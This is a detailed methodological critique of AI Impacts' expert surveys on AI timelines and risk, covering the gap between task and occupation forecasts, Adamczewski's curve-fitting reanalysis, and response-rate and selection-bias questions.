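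AI Impacts has been inconsistent in how it summarizes the difference between the two forecasts. In the abstract of the first-wave paper, Grace and colleagues gave both figures in one sentence, 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs. In the body, they called FAOL "a logically similar question" and reported that its forecasts were much later, without explaining why. AI Impacts was blunter on its results page, where it listed among its key findings that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts".

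AI Impacts' answer is weakest for the 2022 wave. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, led with a 37-year forecast for HLMI and acknowledged in brackets that this was "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL questions, which had produced much later estimates in 2016. Grace added that the team hadn't yet checked for "the bigger framing effect" in the new data. The summary on the AI Impacts results page for that wave has nearly the same parenthesis, without the word "biasedly". Grace was candid about the omission, but the announcement didn't give readers the 2022 forecast for FAOL, which was 2164, the latest of any wave.

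The abstract of the preprint on the 2023 survey again includes both dates, giving 2047 for HLMI but a 50% chance of FAOL "as late as 2116". In a short section on the gap, Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and list possible causes. AI Impacts gave neither date in its blog announcement. It wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades" and that the two questions had, "as always", received very different answers.

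The October 2025 journal version again gives both dates in the abstract. In the discussion, Grace and colleagues repeat a sentence from the preprint, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts", and shorten the list of explanations. They keep the assumption about science and the lead-in questions, but replace the suggestions about physical work and adoption with a general remark that participants may think of the two milestones as less closely connected. They also compare both dates with forecasts from other groups, such as the forecasting site Metaculus, and find that the HLMI date is similar to these forecasts while the FAOL date is later than all of them. None of these publications attributes a change in presentation to criticism.

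In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace lists experts' inconsistent answers across framings first among the survey's weaknesses, but doesn't separately discuss the gap between tasks and occupations. It deserved separate discussion, because it is the largest inconsistency in the timing questions and has the biggest practical consequences. The former employee calls it "by far my main uncertainty" in interpreting the survey. On that view, a median of 2116 means "maybe never", so the gap leaves open whether the typical researcher expects human-level AI in the foreseeable future.

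### A single pooled date

Adamczewski's remedy is to publish one forecast for both questions. Adamczewski pools all the HLMI and FAOL answers before combining them, resampling the FAOL answers so that each question counts equally. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement.

It would make selective quotation harder, because a writer who wanted the early date would have to look past the headline to find it, and readers could reasonably ask why. AI Impacts has printed both dates in the abstract of every paper, but that evidently hasn't been enough to prevent selective quotation.

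Adamczewski's suggested summary is about when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations", but no respondent saw a milestone worded like that. The combined date describes neither group well. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of the people who forecast HLMI expected even odds by 2073 or sooner, whereas the median respondent on FAOL did not expect them until 2093 (own calculation). The combined date also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. Counting every respondent once would give HLMI more than twice the weight of FAOL and make the date earlier.

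Adamczewski defends pooling the task and occupation answers mainly on grounds of consistency, since AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. But nobody disputes that a respondent who is asked for a year and one who is asked for a probability are forecasting the same event, so averaging their answers at least estimates something definite. Whether the task and occupation questions describe the same event is disputed. If they do, the pooled date is a fair compromise between two distorted measurements, but otherwise it averages the dates of two different events, such as a first crewed landing on Mars and the founding of a permanent city there.

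The pooled figures also understate how much the answers differ. The span from a 20% to an 80% chance is 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and 792 for FAOL alone under AI Impacts' usual method (own calculation). Combining two sets of answers that disagree should widen the range. It narrows because Adamczewski also takes the median of people's curves where AI Impacts takes the mean, a change in which Adamczewski has "very low" confidence. The 2073 date therefore reflects this change as well as the pooling, and on its own it makes expert opinion look more consistent than the old pair of dates did.

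Summaries would be less convenient but more accurate if each gave both dates and a sentence on what respondents actually forecast. AI Impacts has in effect kept the two dates apart for now, since the 2025 journal paper still reports HLMI and FAOL separately, although the AI Impacts website hosts Adamczewski's 2024 analysis, which mentions a plan to use the new code for future waves.

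## Turning individual answers into one forecast

Adamczewski proposed other changes in the 2024 reanalysis besides pooling HLMI with FAOL. Most of the reanalysis is about how AI Impacts fits curves to people's answers and averages the curves to get a date such as 2047.

### From three numbers to a curve

Before fitting any curves, the team cleans each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. If someone types "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changes it to 10. The team also drops sets of answers that are incomplete or impossible. By Grace and colleagues' counts for 2023, this removed 1,356 of 17,793 sets, or just under 8% (own calculation).

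The next step dates from the first wave, when Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. The gamma distribution is a standard choice for waiting times. Its cumulative curve starts at 0% today, climbs, and gets ever closer to 100%. It has two adjustable parameters, one for its shape and one that stretches it along the time axis. Software looks for the pair that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

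$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the respondent attached to a given year and $\hat{p}_i$ is the height of the curve in that year.

Finally, the team takes the mean of all the curves, year by year. Statisticians call the result a mixture. It gives the same probabilities as picking one respondent at random and then drawing a year from that person's forecast.

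The gamma curve often fits well. In 2023, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. If one person gave those answers, a gamma curve drawn exactly through the first two points would reach about 89% at 50 years (own calculation), close to the 90% that person gave.

But a curve with two parameters can generally match only two points, so fitting it to the 10% and 50% points also fixes where it reaches 90%. Adamczewski shows a large error for one respondent, who thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve matches this person's two lower points exactly but gives 99.98% at 150 years. The respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait therefore entered the average as almost zero. Adamczewski calculates that the odds changed by a factor of 777.

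Squared error allows this because it counts only the size of the gap. Going from 90% to 99.98% costs about as much as going from 50% to 60%, although the first is a far bigger change of opinion. Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left[p_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\right]$$

This penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Measured relative to a perfect fit, the penalty for the error for this respondent is about 26 times the penalty for the error from 50% to 60% (own calculation).

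Adamczewski ranked the fits for people given fixed probabilities from best to worst and found the median one acceptable. Problems become visible about two-thirds of the way down the ranking, and more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. In the bad cases, the curve misses the 10% or the 90% point but never the 50% point, so the poor fits are less of a concern for readers who only want the 50% date.

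Adamczewski also complains that the earlier publications never justified the gamma curve. That seems fair, since respondents only entered numbers and never saw the curve that AI Impacts fitted to their answers, so they couldn't object to it.

### When the answer is "never"

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues treated answers of "never" as 100 million years. For 2022, they used the highest number of years that any other respondent had given. They report that the results are not sensitive to the choice of upper bound.

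A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that HLMI may never arrive. Suppose someone answers 5 years, 20 years and "never". By year 100 million, any plausible curve is at practically 100%, ten points above the stated 90%, and small adjustments to the curve can't close that gap. The best fit therefore goes through the first two points and misses the third. It puts a 90% probability on HLMI arriving within about 53 years (own calculation), almost the same forecast as for someone who answered 5, 20 and 50.

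This problem affects very few people. The fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 sample had 875 people. Their mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which implies that about four of them answered "never". The much lower mean for a 50% chance implies that none did (own calculation). Misreading four people's answers can't noticeably change the 2047 date. The problem would matter more if many researchers came to doubt that HLMI is possible.

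### Better curves, same forecast

Adamczewski solves the fitting problem with a family of smooth "flexible" curves that interpolate all three points. The fit is exact, so there is no error to minimise and no need to choose between squared error and log loss.

None of this has much effect on the combined forecast. Switching from squared error to log loss barely changes the average curve, and switching from gamma to flexible curves changes it only slightly more. Adamczewski also tried other standard families, including the Weibull distribution, and got similar results. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the bad ones have so little influence.

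Adamczewski developed the flexible curves, which are proprietary, and offers them through a service called MakeDistribution, so he has a commercial interest in the recommendation. But he is open about this, and he does little to promote the curves when he rates their numerical impact as minimal.

| Change | Effect, according to Adamczewski | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal effect on the combined curve | High |
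| Median instead of mean | High effect on the combined curve | Very low |
| A band showing the middle half of respondents | High effect on how readers understand the results | Very high |

### Mean or median

The choice between mean and median matters because opinions are lopsided. Suppose five researchers give 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% as the chance of some milestone by a certain year. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. For a much later year they might say 20%, 95%, 99%, 100% and 100%, which gives a mean of 83% and a median of 99%. The median is lower at first and higher later, so it produces a steeper curve and a more confident forecast.

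Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for all four named occupations. It is most extreme for FAOL, where respondents' curves for the years 2080 and 2100 fall into two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. In Adamczewski's rerun of the usual method, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a mean can't get to 80% while more than a fifth of the group is still near zero.

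The 50% dates are much more stable. Adamczewski reports that the preferred settings, with medians and flexible curves, give "very similar results for the median year" when HLMI and FAOL are kept separate. So the choice of median mostly affects the early and late ends of the forecast, and critics can't overturn the 2047 date by changing the averaging.

Other ways of combining the curves fail for practical reasons. If years are averaged instead of probabilities, a few very large answers dominate the result. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and the other says either 1% or 0.1%. The ordinary mean is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many respondents write 0% or 100%.

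Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result depends heavily on where the cap is. Adamczewski used the caps to measure how much the ordinary mean discounts extreme views. For this survey, the mean behaves roughly as if every forecast below 10% had been raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%. Adamczewski finds this discounting excessive, because half of the respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

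Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. That is convenient, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Someone who can't tell which researchers are right should be less certain than a typical researcher, and the mean keeps that extra uncertainty, much of which the median discards. AI Impacts therefore has good reason to keep using the mean here.

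The usual way of quoting the results again leaves out some of that uncertainty. The abstracts on the 2023 wave give the years in which HLMI reaches a 10% and a 50% chance, but not the late end of the forecast. In Adamczewski's rerun, the same curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% years and, if at all possible, never quoting the 50% year alone.

### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

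The main charts in the published papers show the average curve with a shaded 95% confidence interval around it. In the first wave's paper, Grace and colleagues say they made this interval by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average. They did this 10,000 times and shaded the range that contained 95% of the results for each year.

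The interval shows how much the average might have changed if different people had happened to respond, not how much the respondents disagree. With enough respondents, the average becomes very precise even if no two of them agree.

In 2023, the 837 people given fixed years for HLMI disagreed widely about its chance of arriving within 20 years, with the 15th percentile answer at 4% and the 85th at 75%. The sampling error on the mean of those answers is at most about 3.5 percentage points either way (own calculation). A reader who mistakes the shaded band for the range of expert opinion will conclude that researchers nearly agree.

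The mistake is easier to make when readers compare survey waves. The number of HLMI forecasts rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which by itself would make the interval about half as wide (own calculation). On a chart showing both intervals, the narrower one could make it look as if researchers were reaching consensus.

AI Impacts had anticipated this in the January 2024 preprint, eleven months before the reanalysis. Grace and colleagues warned in a caption that the interval was thinner because of the larger sample, not because of "respondents' predictions converging". They also drew a random selection of individual forecasts as thin lines behind the average, as in the first wave's paper. In its blog announcement, AI Impacts cited these lines as evidence that individuals "disagreed a lot".

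Adamczewski accepts that the survey team interprets the confidence interval correctly but worries that casual readers may misread it. Plotting randomly chosen individual curves gives an impression of disagreement but doesn't quantify it. Adamczewski instead drops the confidence interval and shades the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of individual curves. On the chart that pools tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents' probabilities for automation range from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A band containing 95% of respondents would have covered almost the whole chart.

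This is the most useful change in the reanalysis because it answers the question most readers have and takes the same space as the old interval.

The top of the new band, which reaches 100% by 2103, mixes respondents' answers with values added by the curve, so it doesn't show that at least a quarter of experts are certain of full automation by then. People given fixed probabilities never state anything above 90%, so a value of 100% for any of them must come from the part of the curve beyond their last answer. People given fixed years can write 100%, but the questionnaire doesn't ask them about any year as late as 2103. Some respondents are certainly overconfident, but we can't tell from the band how many.

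### New code and an old method

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's criticism as a report on its own website in December 2024. Neither AI Impacts nor Adamczewski has described the work as a reply to outside critics. The report came with a complete replacement for the analysis code. The earlier analyses had relied on Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output. To get the results, someone had to run the notebooks' cells by hand in a particular order that nobody had written down. Adamczewski writes that the new code makes the analyses "reproducible for the first time".

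The published numbers contain discrepancies that an outsider could not have resolved from the papers alone, though none of them changes a conclusion. Grace and colleagues explain that the 2022 forecast for HLMI moved from 2059 to 2060 because of small changes to the code and the data cleaning. Adamczewski's rerun of the old method matches the published HLMI date for the 2023 survey but gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116. The appendix to the journal version counts the people whose probabilities fell over time as 206 in one place and 196 in another.

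Adamczewski released the new code and the survey data on GitHub, in *espai*, under the username tadamcz. Users can choose the framing, the type of curve, the loss function and the averaging method, so anyone who disagrees with one of Adamczewski's choices can change it and see how the results change. The code covers only the timing questions, so it can't be used to check the results on extinction. The flexible curves come from a paid service. Adamczewski stored all the fits needed for the 2023 data, but analysing a new wave with those curves would presumably require new fits.

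There is little sign that outsiders have used the repository. In July 2026 it had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Public comments on the reanalysis have mostly been about what its dates imply, and nobody seems to have published a detailed challenge to the method.

Despite the plan to use the new code for future waves, the October 2025 journal paper shows no sign of it. Grace and colleagues still fit gamma curves and take the mean, and their main chart still has a 95% confidence interval with a random subset of individual forecasts behind it. They list R, SPSS and Google Sheets among their software, whereas the new code is in Python, and they don't cite the reanalysis. They do cite a web page they visited in May 2025, so they were still working on the paper well after the reanalysis came out.

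This doesn't break the stated plan, which was about future surveys. The paper covers 2022 and 2023, and the plan would first apply to the 2024 survey, whose results remain unpublished. The team had also preregistered its 2023 analysis, committing to a method in advance, and changing that method afterwards would have invited a different criticism. Neither point explains why the paper lacks a band for the middle half of respondents, which could have gone into an appendix without changing any forecast. AI Impacts' page for the 2023 survey, last edited in July 2025, still defines the aggregate forecast as the average of gamma curves.

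## Response rates and who chose to answer

However AI Impacts fits its curves, they describe only the researchers who answered. In 2023, about 85% of those it contacted did not, and their opinions may have affected that decision. Someone who finds talk of AI causing human extinction silly has less reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about the future of AI than someone who worries about it. If enough people decided this way, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

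A low response rate doesn't cause an error by itself. For any average or percentage,

$$\text{error} = (1 - \text{response rate}) \times (\text{respondents' figure} - \text{non-respondents' figure})$$

so there is no error if the two groups think alike. But at a 15% response rate, 85% of any difference between them goes straight into the published figure. Take the 38% of respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI. If none of the silent researchers would have done so, the true figure is about 6%. If all of them would have, it is about 91%. At a response rate of 60%, the same worst cases would be 23% and 63% (own calculation). Nobody believes either extreme, but the answers alone can't exclude them.

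*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, and within four hours a commenter called lilly argued against relying on them. The commenter expected unconcerned researchers to be less likely to open the survey, and thought the "loaded nature" of its content made bias especially likely. The commenter added that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates this low. JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, asks for more than 60%, and the BMJ for more than 65%.

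Grace replied that the invitations had not been that specific about the topic, and asked why lilly thought researchers were unconcerned. In response, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the previous survey didn't match the views of friends and colleagues. That is weak evidence, since people's friends aren't a random sample either. But lilly's main claim, that a survey with a 15% response rate can't rule out the bias, doesn't depend on what the professors said.

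### Whether 15% is low

Grace and colleagues say their response rates are within the typical range for a large expert survey. They mainly compare them with a 2003 analysis by Michael Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and lower rates for longer invitation lists. For lists of more than 20,000 people, Hamilton's analysis implies a rate of around 10%. Surveys of scientists also tend to have lower response rates than average. For example, a National Research Council survey of life scientists had a rate of 15.7%.

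Hamilton wrote guidance for industry twenty years before the 2023 wave, so the analysis is a rough guide to how machine learning researchers respond to an email offering them $50. The allowance for long lists may also be too generous. Long lists presumably get low response rates because the messages are impersonal or many recipients have little connection to the subject, but AI Impacts wrote to researchers individually about their own field.

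Other surveys of AI researchers are a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues sent their 2019 survey to 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences as AI Impacts' early samples, and 524 took part. The NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, had 327 participants from a target population of 6,323. The 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which overtook AI Impacts' in size, had a response rate of 4%.

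| Survey | Participants | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% (own calculation) |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 327 | 5% of target population (own calculation) |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,250 (own calculation) | 4% |

AI Impacts does well by this standard. In its FAQ, it emphasizes the contrast with O'Donovan and colleagues, and adds that they didn't choose their survey population transparently, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. This is one survey team's assessment of another, and it shows only that AI Impacts' method is better than a weak one.

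The FAQ answers the question "Did the survey have a low response rate?" with "No" and explains that 15% is broadly typical or high. But lilly had rejected that defence 21 months earlier, because being typical doesn't help if typical expert surveys can't rule out serious bias. AI Impacts has not publicly discussed the medical journals' thresholds, although it could reasonably have said that a threshold is a crude tool. A survey with a 60% response rate can be badly biased and one with 15% can be nearly unbiased, depending on why people didn't respond.

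A smaller complaint, which Grace and colleagues could easily have fixed, was that the preprint didn't give the response rate until around page 20. According to lilly, standard practice is to report it up front. The journal version's abstract has two sentences on participation bias, but the 15% response rate still doesn't appear until the sixteenth page.

### Vague invitations

Since the first wave, AI Impacts has tried to keep the survey's subject from influencing who chooses to answer. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals, and the 2022 one did not mention risk, timelines or human-level AI. The 2023 email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress".

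The 2023 invitation email was vague, but it included some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who investigated, or who already knew of the survey, which was famous by then, could have worked out what it was about. AI Impacts considers the effect small, partly because the linked pages don't put extinction in the foreground. It also points out that in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of the group, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that fame produced the result, but it doesn't address the possibility that people who expect AI to be momentous are drawn to any survey on its future, whoever sends it.

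In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey (15%) left without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, they could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the risk was negligible, including them would lower the share of people giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from 58% to 49% (own calculation), just enough to bring the median below 5%. That assumption is far too pessimistic, since some of them must have been busy. The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a much bigger unknown.

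### Logos

The names on the invitation could affect which researchers chose to answer. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, using Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and no name. AI Impacts reports that all the logo combinations got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. That includes combinations with MIRI's logo, which ought to have had the strongest effect because MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, is best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. They were especially high for invitations from Oxford and especially low for those from Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute.

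Grace says that this "was not a careful scientific experiment". The aim was to raise the response rate, so Grace sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and favoured whatever seemed to be working. AI Impacts has not published the batch sizes. If a variant went to 100 people, chance could move an 8.5% response rate by more than five points either way (own calculation).

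Even a careful test of how the logo affected the response rate could have missed its effect on who responded. A MIRI logo might attract ten worried researchers and repel ten sceptical ones, which would change the results but not the response rate. To detect that, AI Impacts would have to compare the answers people gave under each logo, and it has not reported doing so.

### Reminders and payment

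Reminders raise response rates. In 2022 the rate roughly doubled, from 8–9% to 17%, after several reminders. In 2023 the team announced the survey by email beforehand and then sent most people four reminders in nine days. The short period may have reduced responses, since each of the two earlier surveys stayed open for more than seven weeks.

The evidence on payment is less clear. In 2022 AI Impacts usually offered $50, and Grace later doubted that the money had made much difference. When lilly proposed paying people $100, Grace answered that the team had tried that in 2022 and "if anything it lowered the response rate". The commenter found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant, but got no reply in the thread.

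In the 2023 wave, AI Impacts ran a randomized trial of paying respondents. It put its 20,066 email addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. After four days it compared the two groups and decided to pay everybody, including the unpaid group. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but neither the journal paper nor AI Impacts' results page gives the two rates. With groups of this size, a difference of about three percentage points would have been distinguishable from chance (own calculation), so "substantially" could mean anything from a modest improvement to a doubling.

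The size of that improvement also indicates how many people took part for the money. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended the survey in the forum thread, argued that if people take part for the money, their opinions have less influence on who responds. If the rates were, say, 8% without payment and 16% with it, about half of the paid respondents took part because of the $50. If they were 12% and 15%, only a fifth did. AI Impacts presumably has the actual rates and would lose nothing by publishing them.

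AI Impacts could also compare the answers of the paid and unpaid groups during those four days. People who respond only when paid are a little like people who don't respond at all, so a difference in opinion between the two groups would be a direct sign of selection. So would a difference between people who answered the first email and people who needed four reminders. Grace and colleagues report neither comparison. The offer of payment was also less attractive in some countries, where the payment service allowed only donations to charity.

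### More venues

The change from two publication venues to six made the survey bigger, which reduces random error but not a bias in who answers.

Adding four venues in 2023 provided a useful check on self-selection, because many authors there had never received the survey before. If earlier participants were coming back because they cared about the topic, the new people should have diluted their influence. AI Impacts notes that the answers on existential risk stayed similar. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both years, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Opinions may have changed, the new invitees may have been less worried, or the 2022 sample may have been more self-selected. The journal paper compares old and new venues only on the dates people forecast, so it can't separate these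 explanations.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Grace and colleagues had worked to address earlier criticism that too few respondents represented the field. The larger 2023 sample is therefore one of the few changes with a reported link to criticism. AI Impacts has not said that criticism prompted the payment trial or its comparison of respondents with non-respondents, which it had already made for the first wave.

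### How respondents differed from non-respondents

In 2016 the team compared the people who answered with a random sample of about 400 who hadn't, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. It has not reported a similar check for 2022. For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that four groups were under-represented.

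| Group | Participation relative to the comparison group | How the group's opinions differed |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes as academia, slightly more weight on good ones |
| Women | 66% | Less weight on extreme outcomes of either kind |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% overall |
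| Asia | 84% | HLMI forecast 11 years sooner, and a 10% median on the extinction questions instead of 5% |

The comparison group differs slightly between rows. Grace and colleagues compare industry researchers and women with non-respondents, and the other two groups with the average for everyone. In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares women with the average for everyone too. The choice changes the ratios by only a few points (own calculation). The figure for women is rough anyway, because women made up only around one in ten of either sample.

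The abstract of the journal version summarises these results as "most groups responded at similar rates", which overstates the similarity for three of the four groups in the table.

Still, none of these imbalances seems to have inflated the estimates of risk. Industry researchers answered less often but gave the same median. Highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. AI Impacts points out that correcting for the shortage of respondents from Asia would make the results slightly more alarming. It would also make the HLMI date a little under a year earlier (own calculation, from the regions of the people who answered that question). Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, asked the team to make this kind of correction by giving more weight to groups that had answered less, though he expected the effect to be small. The journal version, published 21 months later, has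 no weighted results.

AI Impacts also concludes that seniority had little effect on views about extremely bad outcomes. This is true of citations, nearly true of the year people started their doctorates, and slightly less true of time in the field. Among people with at least five years in their current field, 54% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share falls to 51% for those with at least ten years and 48% for those with at least twenty, so the median for the most experienced group is below 5%. AI Impacts doesn't give the size of these groups, so the trend could be noise. It also hasn't published response rates by time in the field.

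All of these checks have the same weakness, because citations and employers are only loosely connected to opinions about AI. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond than sceptics with the same job, seniority and nationality, a demographic comparison will not show it.

### How much selection it would take

Christiano's contribution to the forum thread was to ask for a number. Suppose that people who give at least some threshold probability answer the survey *r* times as often as everyone else. If a share *p* of respondents are above the threshold, the share of all researchers above it is

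$$\frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}$$

The results for the question on the long-run impact of HLMI are as follows (own calculation).

| How much more often the worried answer | True share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often (as published) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 48% |
| 2 times | 23% | 41% |
| 3 times | 17% | 31% |

Christiano considered a threefold difference implausible, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one. The invitation was about progress in AI, and a person's view of extinction risk is only one of many things that might affect whether they answer. If each of those things doubled or tripled the response rate, their combined effects would be absurdly large. Statisticians call this the piranha problem. The biggest demographic differences in the data were about 1.5-fold, so Christiano took that as a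 sensible guess for differences by opinion too. A difference of that size could shift the results in either direction, so a published figure of 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

That seems a fair guess, and it is reassuring for the 10% threshold. But Christiano did not apply it to the median, the figure that made the headlines. Only 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, so the true median would be below 5% if people who would say 5% or more were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who would say less. That corresponds to response rates of about 17% and 13% (own calculation). A gap of four or five points is easy to imagine, and no check that AI Impacts has reported could have detected it.

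So the two ways of stating the result are not equally secure. The statement that the typical AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome could be wrong after a fairly mild amount of selection. The statement that a large minority do so is much harder to overturn, since even threefold selection leaves it at nearly a third. Grace and colleagues choose the first kind when they write that the similarity of answers across questions and groups appears to be "robust evidence" that a majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. The same people answered all those questions, so agreement between them can't reveal much about the people who answered none. (A median of 3% might also count as nontrivial, of course.)

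As Christiano noted, selection interferes less with comparisons between questions, such as which tasks AI will master first, or with comparisons over time. Comparisons over time do assume that the selection stays about the same from wave to wave.

### People who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' best evidence on whether people's opinions affected who responded comes from a question about how much thought they had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the most involved answer, "a great deal", which came with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says that a few people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But it treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of the sample.

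If so, they can't have produced the median. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents did too (own calculation).

The FAQ then narrows the sample to respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" (for example, it had come up in conversation a few times) or "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it). Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to promote their view of it, and most of them would not have recognised the survey or its authors.

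This is a strong reply to the usual version of the criticism, that many activists answer the survey and raise the median, because the median would be the same without them.

This reply is weaker against the claim that dismissive people stayed away. A researcher who had thought little about the subject and considered it science fiction could have closed the survey on seeing the first questions, while an equally uninformed but more open-minded colleague carried on. The low-thought respondents would then be just as unrepresentative as the rest. The subgroup also doesn't include people who had thought about AI risk at length, decided it was nonsense and refused to take part on principle. Such people exist, and they would have been in the high-thought group if they had answered.

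In 2024 AI Impacts tried to find out how common principled refusals are by including a link where people could explain why they were declining. It sent tens of thousands of invitations, and 12 people used the link. Two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts takes this to suggest that principled refusals could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks even that is unlikely, and says the effect on the results would be small. At 10% the effect would be small, since even if all those people would have answered below 5%, the share of researchers at or above 5% would fall only from 58% to about 53%. But two out of twelve is 17%, which would bring the share to almost exactly half. With so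 few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 48% (own calculation), so the poll is too small to support either side.

The journal paper also has a table that seems to show a different relationship between thought and worry, but readers should treat it with caution. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% can't be right if the next table is, because that table gives both groups a median of 5%. It doesn't fit the overall results either, since it would leave at most about 30 answers above 10% among the 970 or so people in neither group (own calculation). Perhaps the columns are the wrong way round. Swapping them would reconcile the figures for extremely good outcomes with the next table, but the 71% would still be wrong. The 5% median for people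 who had thought little does not depend on this table.

### A similar survey with a lower median

Since nobody can interview the 85% who did not respond, the closest thing to an outside check is another team's survey of similar researchers. Zhang and colleagues asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 about the long-run impact of HLMI, using the same five outcomes as AI Impacts. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys three years earlier and three years later.

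Grace and colleagues report this result and call their findings "broadly in line" with earlier expert surveys, but they say in the same sentence that those surveys "differ substantially from each other", so the comparison offers little reassurance. The 2019 answers are much like those from 2016 on the other outcomes, with a median of 20% for an extremely good outcome in both surveys. They differ mostly on the bad outcomes, where critics suspect a bias.

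The 2% figure is not necessarily less biased than the 5% figure. Zhang had co-authored the 2016 survey, and the 2019 team had its own links to the Future of Humanity Institute, so the 2019 survey was not run by neutral outsiders. About 80% of researchers did not respond to it, and it reworded many of AI Impacts' questions. Estimates of small probabilities are sensitive to such things, and the gap between 2% and 5% may only reflect which round number comes to mind. But two surveys with similar populations and response rates produced medians that differ by a factor of 2.5, so the exact figure of 5% deserves little weight.

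### Paying fewer people more

The most practical suggestion in the forum thread came from lilly, who proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 each. Paying the existing survey's 2,778 respondents $50 each comes to about $139,000. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that lilly's plan would cost $400,000, but only people who answered would be paid, so even a 30% response rate would cost $120,000. Will Aldred, another commenter, estimated that the existing survey cost two or three times as much as an average in-depth project at the research group Rethink Priorities. Greenblatt and Christiano both thought the money was well spent.

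At a 30% response rate, the smaller survey would have 1,200 respondents. That would be plenty for the question on long-run impact, with a margin of error under three percentage points, but each of the 39 narrow tasks would get only about 110 answers instead of 250 (own calculation). The response rate would still be half of what JAMA asks for.

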